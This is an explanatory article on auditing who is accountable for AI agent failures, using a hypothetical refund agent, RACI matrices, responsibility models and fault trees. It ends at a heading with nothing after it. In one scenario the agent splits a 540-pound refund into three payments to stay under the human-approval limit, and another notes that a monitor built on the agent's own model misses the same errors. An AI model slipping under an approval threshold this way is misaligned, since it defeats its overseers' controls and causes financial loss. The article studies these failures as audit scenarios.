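# Auditing who is accountable in AI agent systems before deployment

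## What an accountability chain is and how it breaks

An AI agent system is a language model together with the software, tools, permissions and people through which it takes actions, such as editing a database record or paying out money. An action's accountability chain is the sequence of people and organisations who must answer for it, from whoever authorised it to whoever repairs the harm if it goes wrong. An accountability gap is a failure that no person or organisation has to answer for.

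An accountability audit tries to find these gaps before the system is deployed. The auditors describe how each part of the system could fail. For each failure, they record who would detect it, who could stop it, who would repair the damage and who would answer for the outcome. No single standard procedure appears to exist, but management practice, safety engineering and accident investigation each supply part of one.

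### The parts of an agent system and their owners

Singapore's media and technology regulator has published a convenient inventory. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists eight components of a simple agent:

- a model, which interprets requests and chooses what to do
- instructions in ordinary language that set the agent's role and limits
- memory of earlier interactions or outside information
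- planning and reasoning, the model's ability to break a task into steps
- tools, through which the agent reads or changes other systems
- protocols, the standard formats in which it communicates with tools and other agents
- controls, such as access limits and human approvals
- logging and monitoring

Engineers often use the word harness for the software around the model that gives it tools, limits, memory, logs and checks.

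One firm rarely supplies all of this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a supply chain in which a developer trains the model, a deployer adapts it to a particular use (typically on cloud infrastructure) and a user puts it to work. Users understand best what they need the system for and what would happen if it failed, but they may know nothing about weaknesses that the developer has already found. No single party has a complete picture or controls the whole chain.

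The parties still start with some obligations. For example, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the EU's data protection law already requires whoever controls personal data to comply with its principles and be able to demonstrate it. On this view, the difficulty is making existing duties, which law and contracts attach to particular roles, work across several firms. This problem is narrower than inventing accountability for AI from scratch, and more practical to audit.

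### An invented example: the refund agent

In this hypothetical example, an online retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. Six roles are involved: an outside vendor and the retailer's product lead, platform engineer, support supervisor, finance controller and on-call engineer.

| Part | What it does | Who supplies or runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the customer's message and decides on the refund | Vendor |
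| Instructions | Set out the refund policy for the model | Product lead and team |
| Order database tool | Looks up what the customer bought | Platform engineer |
| Payment tool | Sends the money | Platform engineer runs it; finance controller oversees the account it draws on |
| Supervisor queue | Holds refunds above 200 pounds for human approval | Support supervisor |
| Monitoring alert | Warns of an unusual rise in refunds | Platform engineer configures it; on-call engineer receives it |

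The design is fairly standard. IMDA itself gives a payment above a set amount as an example of a step where an otherwise independent agent should wait for a human. Accountability depends on what being named commits people to, but a quick review might well conclude that accountability is in order because every part has a name beside it.

### What it means to be answerable

The most useful definition comes from the study of government. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens needed a definition narrow enough to check whether European public bodies were accountable. He describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

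The forum can be a manager, a court, an auditor or a professional body. Consequences range from fines to bad publicity, and the forum does not have to impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to act. But consequences must be possible, because for Bovens that possibility separates being held to account from merely providing information.

The definition excludes much of what is often called accountability, including transparency. If the refund agent logs every decision but nobody has the job of reading the log, questioning the product lead about it and acting on the reply, the log makes nobody answerable. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications built on language models, pairs each actor with the documents through which others can hold it answerable. The model provider's documents include evaluation reports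 and a model card (a published summary of a model's properties and limits), and the deploying organisation's include its governance policy, allocation of roles and audit trails. A forum can use these documents to question the actor, but someone still has to take on the forum's role.

Bovens also explains why accountability forms a chain. In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants. Accountability runs in the opposite direction, so a minister is a forum for civil servants and an actor before parliament. The retailer's directors similarly delegate refunds to managers, who delegate them to staff and the agent.

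The comparison is imperfect here because the last delegate is software. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* that an AI system can have tasks but not duties or liability, since no legal system treats it as a person and most philosophers do not regard it as a moral agent. Tasks can therefore be delegated to the model, but accountability has to start with a person or an organisation. In *The accountability vacuum*, an opinion article, Medsker and Virmani (2026) warn that calling a failure "autonomous behavior" tends to end the inquiry too early. The agent's choice still depends on the people who defined its permissions, designed its training and authorised its deployment.

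### Four senses of responsibility

When people ask who was responsible for a failure, they may mean quite different things. Porter and colleagues separate four senses, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart:

- Causal responsibility means that an act or omission was a cause of the outcome. It need not be the main cause. The test they suggest is whether it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were sufficient to produce the outcome.
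- Role responsibility covers the tasks that come with a position, along with its moral and legal duties.
- Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation.
- Moral responsibility means that the outcome came from someone's voluntary conduct and that they could reasonably have foreseen it. Blame is appropriate if they also fell short of a duty or of an expected standard of care.

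In practice, a party can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. In this scheme, causing a harm is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility, but sufficient for neither. The law makes exceptions to the causal requirement. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) note in *What's my role?* that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as employers are for their employees.

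An audit before deployment deals mostly with role responsibility, since liability requires a harm and none has happened yet. Porter and colleagues give four criteria for a well-assigned role. The duty should be clearly stated and appropriate to its context. The person should be able to perform it with the abilities and support available. The duty should not conflict with their other duties, as it would for an engineer who must both deliver on time and refuse to deliver anything unsafe. An auditor can check each criterion by asking the person what they know, what they are allowed to do and what else they have to achieve.

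### Why responsibility gets lost

The oldest explanation is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980 in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Many people contribute in many ways to what a large organisation does, so it is hard, even in principle, to identify who is responsible for the result. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) explains the drawbacks of the two obvious remedies. Punishing individuals can mean punishing people who could not have prevented the outcome, while blaming only the organisation makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all. Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, because if it works for one person, it works for each of the others in turn, and then nobody is responsible.

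Thompson's own proposal comes close to an audit. He would have organisations designate overseers in advance to monitor how the organisation works and recommend changes. If the overseers neglect that job, it will be clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the disaster. The overseers need to be independent and knowledgeable, and Thompson admits that these requirements conflict, because the people who know most tend to be insiders. He also admits that his remedy adds to the number of people involved. He supports the proposal with argument and with sketches of three organisational failures, which he calls illustrative, so it remains untested.

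Learning machines add a different difficulty, which Matthias describes in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argues that people are responsible only for what they can know about and control. An ordinary machine comes with an operating manual, which in effect transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible for the consequences if the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Matthias then imagines an elevator that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in its building and one day strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, so Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold the manufacturer responsible. He calls such cases the responsibility gap.

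Unlike the elevator, the refund agent does not retrain its model while it works. Its behaviour shifts mainly when the vendor or the product team changes something. Some of the unpredictability remains, but a person could test the system again after each change.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one gap among several. They distinguish:

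- a culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame because nobody could have predicted or prevented the harm
- a moral accountability gap, where people cannot explain their own decisions to others, like a doctor relying on an opaque diagnostic system
- a public accountability gap, where public bodies cannot explain decisions to a forum, for example because private contractors built the software
- an active responsibility gap, where designers or users do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it

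They add that bureaucracies and companies can produce such gaps without any machine learning. An audit can directly address active responsibility by telling people their duties in advance and giving them the means to perform them. It can do much less about culpability for truly unforeseeable harms, and some philosophers regard such gaps as unavoidable.

When an automated system fails, blame can also fall on the wrong person, someone who had little control over the system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

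One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from a misleading reading. Plant managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but had kept the reactor running. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error. Elish argues that although the operators made mistakes, the blame they received was out of proportion to the control they had.

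The law can have a similar effect. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) considers a doctor who must accept or reject an AI system's recommendation. If the patient is harmed, suing the software company requires proving a defect in an opaque product, which is difficult and expensive. A negligence claim against the doctor needs less evidence, and the doctor's employer can pay. The doctor becomes a liability sink, absorbing liability as a heat sink absorbs heat. The paper's argument concerns British law and medicine, but the retailer's support supervisor, who approves what the agent proposes, is in a comparable position.

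### Five defects an audit can look for

These explanations suggest five defects that an auditor can look for in an accountability chain. This is a working list, not a published standard, although parts of it have precedents. For example, Ryan and colleagues cite earlier work that looked for unassigned, duplicated or uncommunicated duties in safety-critical systems.

- Nobody assigned: a failure could happen and no one has the duty to detect it, stop it, repair it or answer for it.
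- Mutual reliance: two parties each believe that the other is dealing with it. This is harder to spot than an empty box, because both will say in good faith that the matter is covered.
- Wrong party assigned: the duty belongs with someone who has better knowledge or control, or it conflicts with the assigned person's other goals. A product lead with a target for cutting refund costs should not be the only judge of whether the agent refuses too many customers.
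- Nominal owner: a document lists someone as accountable who lacks the information, time or authority to affect the outcome.
- Nobody to complain to: the person who suffers the harm has no way to demand an explanation or a remedy.

A nominal owner is easy to miss because the paperwork looks complete. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) define a responsibility gap as a mismatch between assigned responsibility and actual control. They argue that at least one accountable person must have both decisive control and an informed understanding of what the system does. For each person listed as accountable, an auditor can ask what that person would see and what they could do about it.

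### Four ways the refund agent could fail

In the vendor update case, the vendor replaces the model with a newer version. The instructions stay the same, but the new model applies "damaged on arrival" more strictly and refuses refunds that the old one granted. The product lead assumed that the vendor would announce any change that mattered, while the vendor assumed that its customers would test each version against their own policies. This is mutual reliance, and a hasty fix can make it worse. For example, a contract that makes the vendor responsible for noticing changed refund decisions gives the job to the wrong party, because the vendor sees neither the retailer's refund records nor its complaints.

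In the split-refund case, a customer asks for 540 pounds back. The agent has instructions to settle complaints quickly and the supervisor queue is slow, so it sends three payments of 180 pounds. Each is under the limit, so none reaches the queue. This happens only because the model divides the sum, the limit applies to single payments, and the payment tool accepts several payments on one order. Each of these conditions is a cause by the test that Porter and colleagues use, and each has a different owner. The retailer's documents, however, name the support supervisor as accountable for large refunds. The supervisor never saw this one and is a nominal owner, but is also the person most likely to be blamed when the finance controller finds the loss.

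At two in the morning, a monitoring alert reports a surge in refunds. The on-call engineer sees it within minutes but has no permission to disable the payment tool. Only the platform engineer can do that, only the product lead may order it, and neither works at night, so nobody has both the duty and the power to stop the agent until morning. Medsker and Virmani list the speed of autonomous systems among the reasons human oversight fails, but here the on-call engineer is fast enough and lacks only the authority. Adding the engineer's name to the empty box would only create another nominal owner unless the permission came with it.

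In the case of the refused customer, the agent wrongly rejects a valid claim and closes the conversation. The customer writes again, reaches the same agent and gets the same answer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe citizens who cannot find out whom to turn to when a public body's data are wrong, and this customer has much the same problem with a private company. Someone at the retailer may well be accountable to the directors for the quality of refund decisions, but the directors will not ask about a case they have never heard of. The monitoring alert will not detect the case either, because it is triggered by a rise in refunds and a wrongful refusal lowers the count. The customer's complaint is the only sign of the error, and it reaches only the agent that made it.

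## Tables that assign responsibility: RACI matrices and responsibility models

Many organisations already use a table to record who does what. In a RACI matrix the rows are tasks, the columns are roles, and a letter in each cell marks the part that a role plays in a task. Temple University's *RACI Matrix Template*, a course handout, gives the usual meanings:

- Responsible (R): the people who do the work.
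- Accountable (A): the one person who owns the outcome, approves the work and makes the final decisions.
- Consulted (C): people who give advice or expertise, in a two-way exchange.
- Informed (I): people who hear about progress or results but do not contribute.

The handout's main rule is that each task has exactly one A. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes the same convention, in which several people may share the work but only one has the authority to approve or reject it.

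### Where the chart came from

Charts of this kind go back at least to the 1950s, when Alfred Larke presented the "linear responsibility chart" as a new tool for executives. Management writers later added a procedure for filling one in. In *Responsibility Charting in Corrections*, Gilmore and Nelson describe an early use at the Michigan Department of Corrections, which split its probation and parole services into three regions in October 1976. Central office staff and regional managers then disagreed about who decided what. A small group listed 35 recurring decisions, and each participant privately marked the part each office should play in each decision under the new plan. The whole group then negotiated the results line by line.

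The ballots showed considerable confusion. On property leases, for instance, ten people wanted central office to approve the decision, although the reorganisation was meant to take such decisions away from it. Nine thought the regional administrator should approve leases, while seven thought the administrator should only give advice. The group eventually left leases to the regions and agreed that central office did not need to be told about them.

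An audit could usefully borrow the private ballot, in which each person marks who is responsible separately. Gilmore and Nelson describe a manager who expects only to approve a decision while colleagues expect that manager to start the work, so each side waits for the other and nothing happens. A chart that one person fills in will probably hide this mutual reliance. If the refund agent's vendor and product lead separately marked who tests a new model version, each might well name the other.

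In the Michigan chart, A stood for "approve". Approvers were accountable for bad decisions they let through, and whoever held the R was accountable for failures to act. The modern A covers the whole outcome, including things the accountable person never saw, which makes it easier to create an owner in name only.

The participants were enthusiastic and agreed on every decision. However, one of the two authors was a deputy director of the department, and the article does not measure whether decisions improved afterwards.

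### A matrix for the refund agent

Here is how the retailer might fill in a matrix for its refund agent. "A/R" means that one role holds both letters.

| Task | Vendor | Product lead | Platform engineer | Support supervisor | Finance controller | On-call engineer | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply and update the model | A/R | I | | | | | |
| Write the refund instructions | | A/R | | C | C | | |
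| Decide on and pay refunds up to 200 pounds | | A | | | I | | R |
| Approve refunds above 200 pounds | | I | | A/R | I | | |
| Run the payment tool | | I | A/R | | C | I | |
| Configure the monitoring alert | | C | A/R | | | I | |
| Respond to alerts | | I | A | | | R | |

Gilmore and Nelson suggest reading such a chart both by row and by column. A row without an R may mean that everyone is waiting to approve work that nobody starts, and a row with many A's makes it easy to shift blame. A column full of R's may mean one person has too much to do. The retailer's matrix passes these checks, since every row has one A and at least one R.

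Now suppose that refunds surge at two in the morning. The on-call engineer sees the alert and messages the platform engineer and the product lead, which completes the task "respond to alerts". The payment tool is running normally, so the task in that row is done too. Everyone has done their assigned tasks, but the refunds continue until morning because the table doesn't assign anyone to stop them.

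The rows describe routine work. Sommerville notes in *Models for Responsibility Assignment* that duties most often go unassigned when designers forget the exceptions to what normally happens. The retailer could add a row called "stop refunds in an emergency", presumably with the product lead as the A and the platform engineer as the R. This would solve only part of the problem, because both would still be asleep.

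A matrix can cover emergencies if they are listed in it. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for organisations that run agents, includes a row for triggering the emergency stop. Three roles, including the chief information security officer, have an R on that row, so the stop need not depend on one person being available. The design also departs from the usual rule of one A per row by allowing two where an activity needs two signatures.

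### Rows for kinds of action

The rows of a matrix can instead stand for classes of action the agent takes. Agentic AI Wiki's *Accountability & Ownership*, an unsigned online guide, argues that teams draw up a matrix for building an agent but forget to draw one up for what the agent does. Its own matrix gives each class of action a single A. The agent's operator is accountable for reading data and paying refunds up to 1,000, a finance lead for larger refunds, and the data protection officer for deleting a customer's record.

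For the retailer, this would add a row for refusing a refund, which the task matrix lacks. Someone would have to own refusals, and might then ask how a wrongly refused customer can complain. The guide also defines the operator as someone with the authority to pause the agent, and allows the role to be an on-call rotation. If the retailer adopted and enforced that definition, the night alert would reach someone who could pause the agent.

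The split refund would still get through, because each of the three payments of 180 pounds is a correct entry in the row for small refunds, and no row covers the total, where the harm lies. The guide is also only a proposal, with no evidence that charting by action works better in practice. MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems, has a related scheme, based on thirty interviews with executives, that sorts decisions between people and AI by how ambiguous and risky they are. That may help a company decide which actions need a human, but it doesn't address who answers for them.

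### Why software can be Responsible but not Accountable

In the retailer's matrix, the agent has a column and holds one R (responsible). Agentic AI Wiki instead gives the R to the engineering team that built the agent. Either choice can work as long as a person or an organisation holds the A (accountable).

Porter and colleagues argue that software can take on tasks but not duties or liability. Sommerville adds that a person who delegates a task to software keeps the blame or credit for the result.

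*Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) applies the same idea to residual risk, the risk that remains after all tests and controls. Records may show that an agent carried out a software change, but the paper reserves accepting the remaining risk for an identifiable human or institution with the formal authority to refuse. The paper leaves open whether future law might treat AI systems as legal persons.

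*Facilitating Trustworthy Human-Agent Collaboration in LLM-based Multi-Agent System oriented Software Engineering* (Ronanki, 2025) presents a matrix that assigns the planning of a software project to three people and three AI agents. The matrix follows the rule that no agent may be Responsible for a task unless a human is Accountable for it. For example, one agent writes the "user stories" (short descriptions of what users need), and a business analyst is Accountable for them and must check them before the next step begins.

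The example also shows how easy it is to make a mistake in a matrix. Ronanki allows a row to have no A only if the agents have no influence on the result, but the product roadmap row has no A even though two agents are Consulted on it. The gap is small because the text treats the product owner, who holds the R, as accountable too, but the table alone doesn't show this. The example is hypothetical, and one of its three agents does not exist.

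Applying the scheme to the refund agent raises a bigger difficulty. Each of Ronanki's tasks must produce something a person can check before the task counts as complete, but a refund of 150 pounds leaves the account before anyone looks at it. The product lead's A on that row can therefore only mean answering for the agent's refund decisions and checking a sample afterwards, rather than checking each one.

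Templates also differ on whether one person may be both responsible (R) and accountable (A) for a task. *HADA* (2025) includes an illustrative matrix for an AI tool that makes loan decisions, in which the same role approves the tool's deployment and answers for that approval. Automattic's *AI-workflow RACI template*, written for agencies that use AI in client work, is stricter and bars whoever ran the prompt from signing off on the output. Five of the retailer's seven rows combine R and A, so the matrix provides no second person to check the work on those rows.

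Some researchers would give software more responsibility. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of RACI whose rows are scenarios and whose first letter stands for Driver. In one scenario, an agent mishears a command to phone someone. The agent is the Driver and takes the largest share of responsibility, while the user, who approved the call, and the company that made the agent take smaller shares. The paper does not explain how an agent could bear its share. In an audit, this would be worse than leaving a cell empty, because most of the responsibility would go to a party that cannot pay, leaving less for the humans.

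Cranefield and Oren argue more carefully that software agents should be able to explain what they did, answer follow-up questions and accept a correction. In their fictional earthquake scenario, a delivery robot explains why it did not request a new aerial map before taking a blocked route, and the human operator changes the rule it followed. Later, the operator's supervisor holds the operator to account for cutting drone maintenance without consulting a technician. The refund agent might similarly help the investigation by explaining why it made three payments of 180 pounds, but someone at the retailer would still have to recover the money and answer to the directors for the loss.

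### Responsibility models

Responsibility modelling, a software engineering method that began in the 1990s, shows what a person needs in order to do the job, which a RACI letter does not. *Responsibility Modelling*, by Lock, Sommerville and Storer, defines a responsibility as a duty, held by an agent, "to achieve, maintain or avoid some given state", within the norms of the organisation and society. An agent can be a person, a role or an organisation, and in some versions a piece of technology. The duty includes doing the work and being accountable for it.

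The model is a diagram in which rounded boxes stand for duties, names in angle brackets for agents, and labels between vertical bars for resources, which may be information or physical things such as vehicles. Lines connect each duty to the agent who holds it and the resources it requires. A duty that nobody holds is easy to spot because its box has no agent attached, which is how the method exposed a gap in a flood plan for the English city of Carlisle.

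The duty for the night alert is to stop refunds during a surge. Whoever holds this duty needs a warning, permission to disable the payment tool and an order to do so. Each comes from a different person, and once the auditors diagram these connections, they can see that nobody on duty at night has all three.

Sommerville lists six weaknesses to look for in such a diagram:

- Unassigned: nobody holds the duty.
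- Duplicated: several agents each believe that they hold it, and may carry it out in conflicting ways.
- Uncommunicated: a document assigns the duty to a role, but nobody has told the person in that role.
- Misassigned: the holder lacks the competence or resources.
- Overloaded: the holder cannot carry out all of their duties properly.
- Fragile: the holder has no backup when they are unavailable.

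Sommerville also warns of responsibility without authority, as when a manager must cut costs but cannot make staffing decisions. To find such cases, auditors can use the organisation chart to check whether each duty's holder can instruct the people on whom the duty depends. Baxter and Sommerville (2011), in *Responsibility Modelling for Resilience*, add conflicting duties as another problem. They also point out that some duplication is useful, because a backup makes a system more resilient, provided that the backup knows when to step in.

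### Guidewords from the chemical industry

The diagram shows how duties should work, but auditors also need to ask how each could go wrong. For this, Lock and colleagues adapted the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the chemical company ICI developed in the 1970s. In a HAZOP, a team applies a fixed list of guidewords, such as "late", "reverse" or "too much", to each step of a process. For every combination that makes sense, the team asks what would follow and what could prevent it.

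Lock and colleagues cut the list to five words that suit duties and resources: early, late, never, insufficient and incorrect. Each entry in their table has six parts, which for the night alert might read as follows:

- Target: the order to disable the payment tool
- Context: a surge in refunds overnight
- Hazard: late
- Risk: low probability, severe effect
- Consequences: losses continue until morning
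- Recommended action: let the on-call engineer act without an order

The risk ratings are deliberately rough. Numerical probabilities would make comparison easier, but Lock and colleagues doubt that untrained users could produce them consistently.

Ryan and colleagues extended this work to AI systems whose failure can injure people. For technical resources, they kept the traditional HAZOP guidewords, which have a long record of use. They said no established method existed for duties, so they wrote seven guidewords, drawing on the earlier responsibility models. The questions in the right-hand column apply these seven guidewords to the refund agent.

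| Guideword | What it suggests | Question for the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient or partial | The work happens but falls short of what it should achieve | What if the product lead tests a new model only on easy claims? |
| Misassigned | The duty does not suit the person who has it | Can the vendor really notice a change in refund decisions? |
| Overloaded | One person has too many duties, or too heavy a one | What if hundreds of refunds are waiting for the supervisor? |
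| Duplicated or conflicting | Two people do the same or similar work, perhaps at odds | What if the supervisor and the agent give a customer different answers? |
| Missing | The work does not happen | What if nobody tests the new model? |
| Early, late or out of order | The timing or sequence is wrong | What if the new model goes live before the test? |
| Incorrect | Something else is wrong with the work | What if the supervisor approves a refund on the wrong order? |

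A team of specialists first lists the people and systems that operate the product, then works back to those who developed it. The team applies the guidewords to each duty and records who relies on the result, what could go wrong and what might reduce the harm. This often creates new duties, which also need owners.

The list also lacks words for "unavailable" and "unauthorised", the two things that go wrong in the night alert. A team might find both problems through "missing" or "late", but Sommerville's warnings about fragility and authority point to them more directly, so it makes sense to use the two lists together. Ryan and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs more validation. Experts have reviewed it, but it has not yet been shown to find and help fix real problems.

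### An audit table

The following table combines these parts as an illustration, not a published standard. Like a HAZOP, it pairs each item with a way it can fail. RACI's R becomes three columns, because different people may detect a failure, stop it and repair the damage. RACI's A becomes "who answers". The last column adapts Sommerville's advice to attach evidence to every duty. Sommerville means records that a duty has been carried out, such as a log of who entered a building, but before deployment the evidence has to show that someone could carry out the duty.

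| Component | Failure scenario | Who detects it | Who can stop it | Who repairs it | Who answers for it | Evidence that each can do so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Vendor's new version refuses claims that the old one granted | Nobody: vendor and product lead rely on each other | Product lead, once aware | Support supervisor reopens the claims | Vendor for the update, product lead for the decisions | None: neither has compared the versions on past claims |
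| Payment tool | Agent pays 540 pounds as three payments of 180 | Finance controller, after the money has gone | Support supervisor, on paper | Finance controller | Support supervisor, on paper | None: payments under the limit never reach the supervisor |
| Monitoring alert | Refunds surge at two in the morning | On-call engineer, within minutes | Nobody until morning | Finance controller, the next day | Product lead | Alert works in tests, but on-call engineer has no permission to disable payments |
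| Model | Agent wrongly refuses a claim and closes the conversation | Only the customer | Nobody | Nobody | Product lead to the directors, nobody to the customer | None: complaints go back to the agent |

The vendor and the product lead each rely on the other to check the vendor's updates. The auditors are likely to write "Nobody" in the row for updates only if they question the two separately. Before each update goes live, the product lead could run the same set of old claims through both versions and compare the decisions. The vendor would give notice and keep the old version available until the comparison is done.

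In the split refund case, the supervisor is the owner in name only. The table lists the supervisor in two cells, but the last column shows that neither entry is true. Replacing the supervisor's name with another would not help. The platform engineer has to apply the limit to the total paid on an order, so that the supervisor sees the case before the money leaves. Someone else then needs to be accountable for the row. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assigning accountability in advance to roles such as the owner of a system or control, instead of relying entirely on finding a single decisive actor afterwards. The retailer could, for instance, make the finance controller accountable for whether the limit works.

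The defect is that no one is assigned to stop the agent at night. The on-call engineer could take on this duty, provided they have permission to disable the payment tool and the product lead agrees in advance. A rehearsal in which the engineer actually turns payments off could serve as evidence for the last column.

The refused customer has nobody to complain to. The retailer could send complaints about refusals to the support supervisor, who would have the power to overturn the decision. But the supervisor, whose queue is already slow, would then be approving large refunds, reopening claims after a bad update and hearing complaints. Fixing the rows one at a time can overload someone who appears in many of them, so the auditors should also read down the columns, as Gilmore and Nelson advise.

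### What the tables cannot do

The four scenarios existed before the audit table did. The table is good for showing who should deal with a known failure, but it can't be used to generate failures that nobody has thought of. *Role & Responsibility Charting*, a guide to RACI, lists missing actions among the common faults in these charts. Such omissions are hard to spot because a missing row leaves no empty cell.

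Guidewords widen the search, but they prompt people to think about one item at a time. A reviewer who applies "duplicated" to the payment tool might think of a customer receiving the same refund twice by mistake. The reviewer is less likely to think of the agent splitting a sum into parts and so avoiding the limit, because that requires considering the model, the limit and the payment tool together. Engineers have separate methods for generating rows, such as failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each component can fail.

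A table also can't show whether the person it names is able to act, or would act as it describes. Sommerville gives an example from a hospital where nurses were responsible for updating a database whenever a bed became free. Researchers who observed the staff found that the nurses sometimes delayed the update to keep a bed for a patient whose planned operation might otherwise be cancelled. The bed manager knew this and walked round the wards to look for free beds. A chart based on job descriptions would have shown who was responsible for the database, but not the delayed updates or the bed manager's rounds.

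Sommerville considers this kind of observation the best way to learn who really does what, but admits organisations rarely have the time or money for it. Asking people is cheaper, though they may forget some of their duties or struggle to describe them. Some organisations would also rather not write down who would take the blame. Even an accurate table goes out of date, and Automattic tells its users to redo theirs if the team or the AI tools change during a long project.

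Acting out the scenarios is a more practical check. Baxter and Sommerville suggest using responsibility models to write scenarios for table-top exercises and simulations. The retailer could send an unannounced test alert at two in the morning and see whether the on-call engineer can stop payments on a copy of the system. If the payments continue, the entry under "who can stop it" is wrong.

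## Methods that search for failures: fault trees and STPA

Three methods from safety engineering can supply failure scenarios for the rows of an audit table. Fault tree analysis starts from a harmful outcome and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from each component and works forward to the consequences of its failure. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how people and software direct and monitor one another. Engineers designed all three to find hazards, so auditors also have to ask who is accountable for each hazard.

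### How a fault tree works

Bell Laboratories developed fault tree analysis in the early 1960s to study the US Air Force's Minuteman missile, as Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) recount in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote *Fault Tree Handbook* for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and it was the leading guide to the method for decades.

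Analysts first choose one unwanted outcome, called the top event. If this event is too general, the tree becomes unmanageable, and if it is too specific, the tree leaves out too much. The Minuteman analysts needed only three trees, including one for the accidental ignition of a motor.

The analysts then identify what could cause the top event and connect these causes to it through gates. An AND gate means that all the events below it must occur. For example, a nuclear plant loses its on-site direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough. For example, a valve might be closed because of a hardware fault, a human error or a test.

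The analysts repeat the question for each new event until they reach basic events, which they do not break down further. If they lack the information to continue, they mark the event with a separate symbol. The retailer would probably use this symbol for the model's wrong decisions, since only the vendor can investigate the model.

The last step is to find the minimal cut sets. A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event, and it is minimal if every event in it is necessary. Suppose the top event occurs when A happens together with either B or C. The minimal cut sets are then {A, B} and {A, C}. The group {A, B, C} is also a cut set, but it isn't minimal because either B or C could be left out.

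A fault tree can include events in which nothing breaks down. Vesely and colleagues give an example from a battle early in the American Civil War, when General Beauregard sent an officer three messages, each amending the last. All three messengers arrived, but in the wrong order, and the battle went worse as a result. The wrong order belongs in the tree as a fault even though no messenger failed. The split refund also belongs in the tree, although the payment tool works correctly.

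A fault tree covers only one top event, and only the causes its analysts find credible. If nobody at the retailer thinks of an agent splitting a refund, the tree will not include it.

### The probability of a wrong refund

The top event in this example is "wrong refund paid and not reversed", and all the numbers are invented. Suppose the retailer has extended its monitoring so that it flags individual payments that look wrong, as well as surges. Three events must all occur:

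- Wrong decision: the agent grants a refund that the policy does not allow. This happens in 0.01 of refunds.
- Below the limit: the payment is small enough to go out without human approval. This is true of 0.9 of refunds.
- Missed alert: the monitor does not flag the payment, or nobody acts on the flag. This happens for 0.2 of wrong refunds.

An AND gate joins the three. If they are independent, meaning that the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the others, their probabilities multiply:

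0.01 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.0018

The retailer should therefore expect 18 such cases in every 10,000 refunds.

The second event is an ordinary condition rather than a fault, since most refunds are small. Fault trees also include such conditions, marked with a house-shaped symbol, because they can be necessary for an accident to happen.

The calculation also assumes that the supervisor stops every wrong refund above the limit, but this simplification has little effect here. If the supervisor approved one in ten of them, this would add 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or 0.2 cases in 10,000.

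Independence matters much more. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a system that has two amplifiers but needs only one to work. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million, but only if nothing makes them fail together.

Now suppose that the retailer's monitor runs on the same vendor's model as the agent. A doctored photograph of a broken vase that fools the agent will then often fool the monitor too. The retailer got its figure of 0.2 by testing the monitor on wrong refunds that its staff had made up. For the wrong refunds that the agent actually pays, the monitor's share of misses is much higher, and the figure for missed alerts is 0.8:

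0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0072

This is 72 cases in 10,000, four times the first estimate, although the other figures are unchanged. The handbook's remedy is to define the later event as "B given the occurrence of A" whenever one event affects another. Here, the retailer needs to know how often the monitor misses a refund that the agent got wrong, and it can find out only by testing the monitor on the agent's own mistakes.

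The first two events may also depend on each other. If the agent split every wrong refund above 200 pounds into smaller payments, the 0.9 would become 1, and the original estimate would rise from 18 cases to 20. Because the extra cases would be the largest refunds, the money lost would grow by a larger proportion than the number of cases.

Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, stress that a fault tree is a qualitative model that analysts can choose to quantify. They report that a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of bringing astronauts back safely from the moon. The result discouraged NASA from quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. For a learned component, whose error rate can be hard to estimate, the structure of the tree may well be more useful than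 its probabilities.

### Writing an owner beside each event

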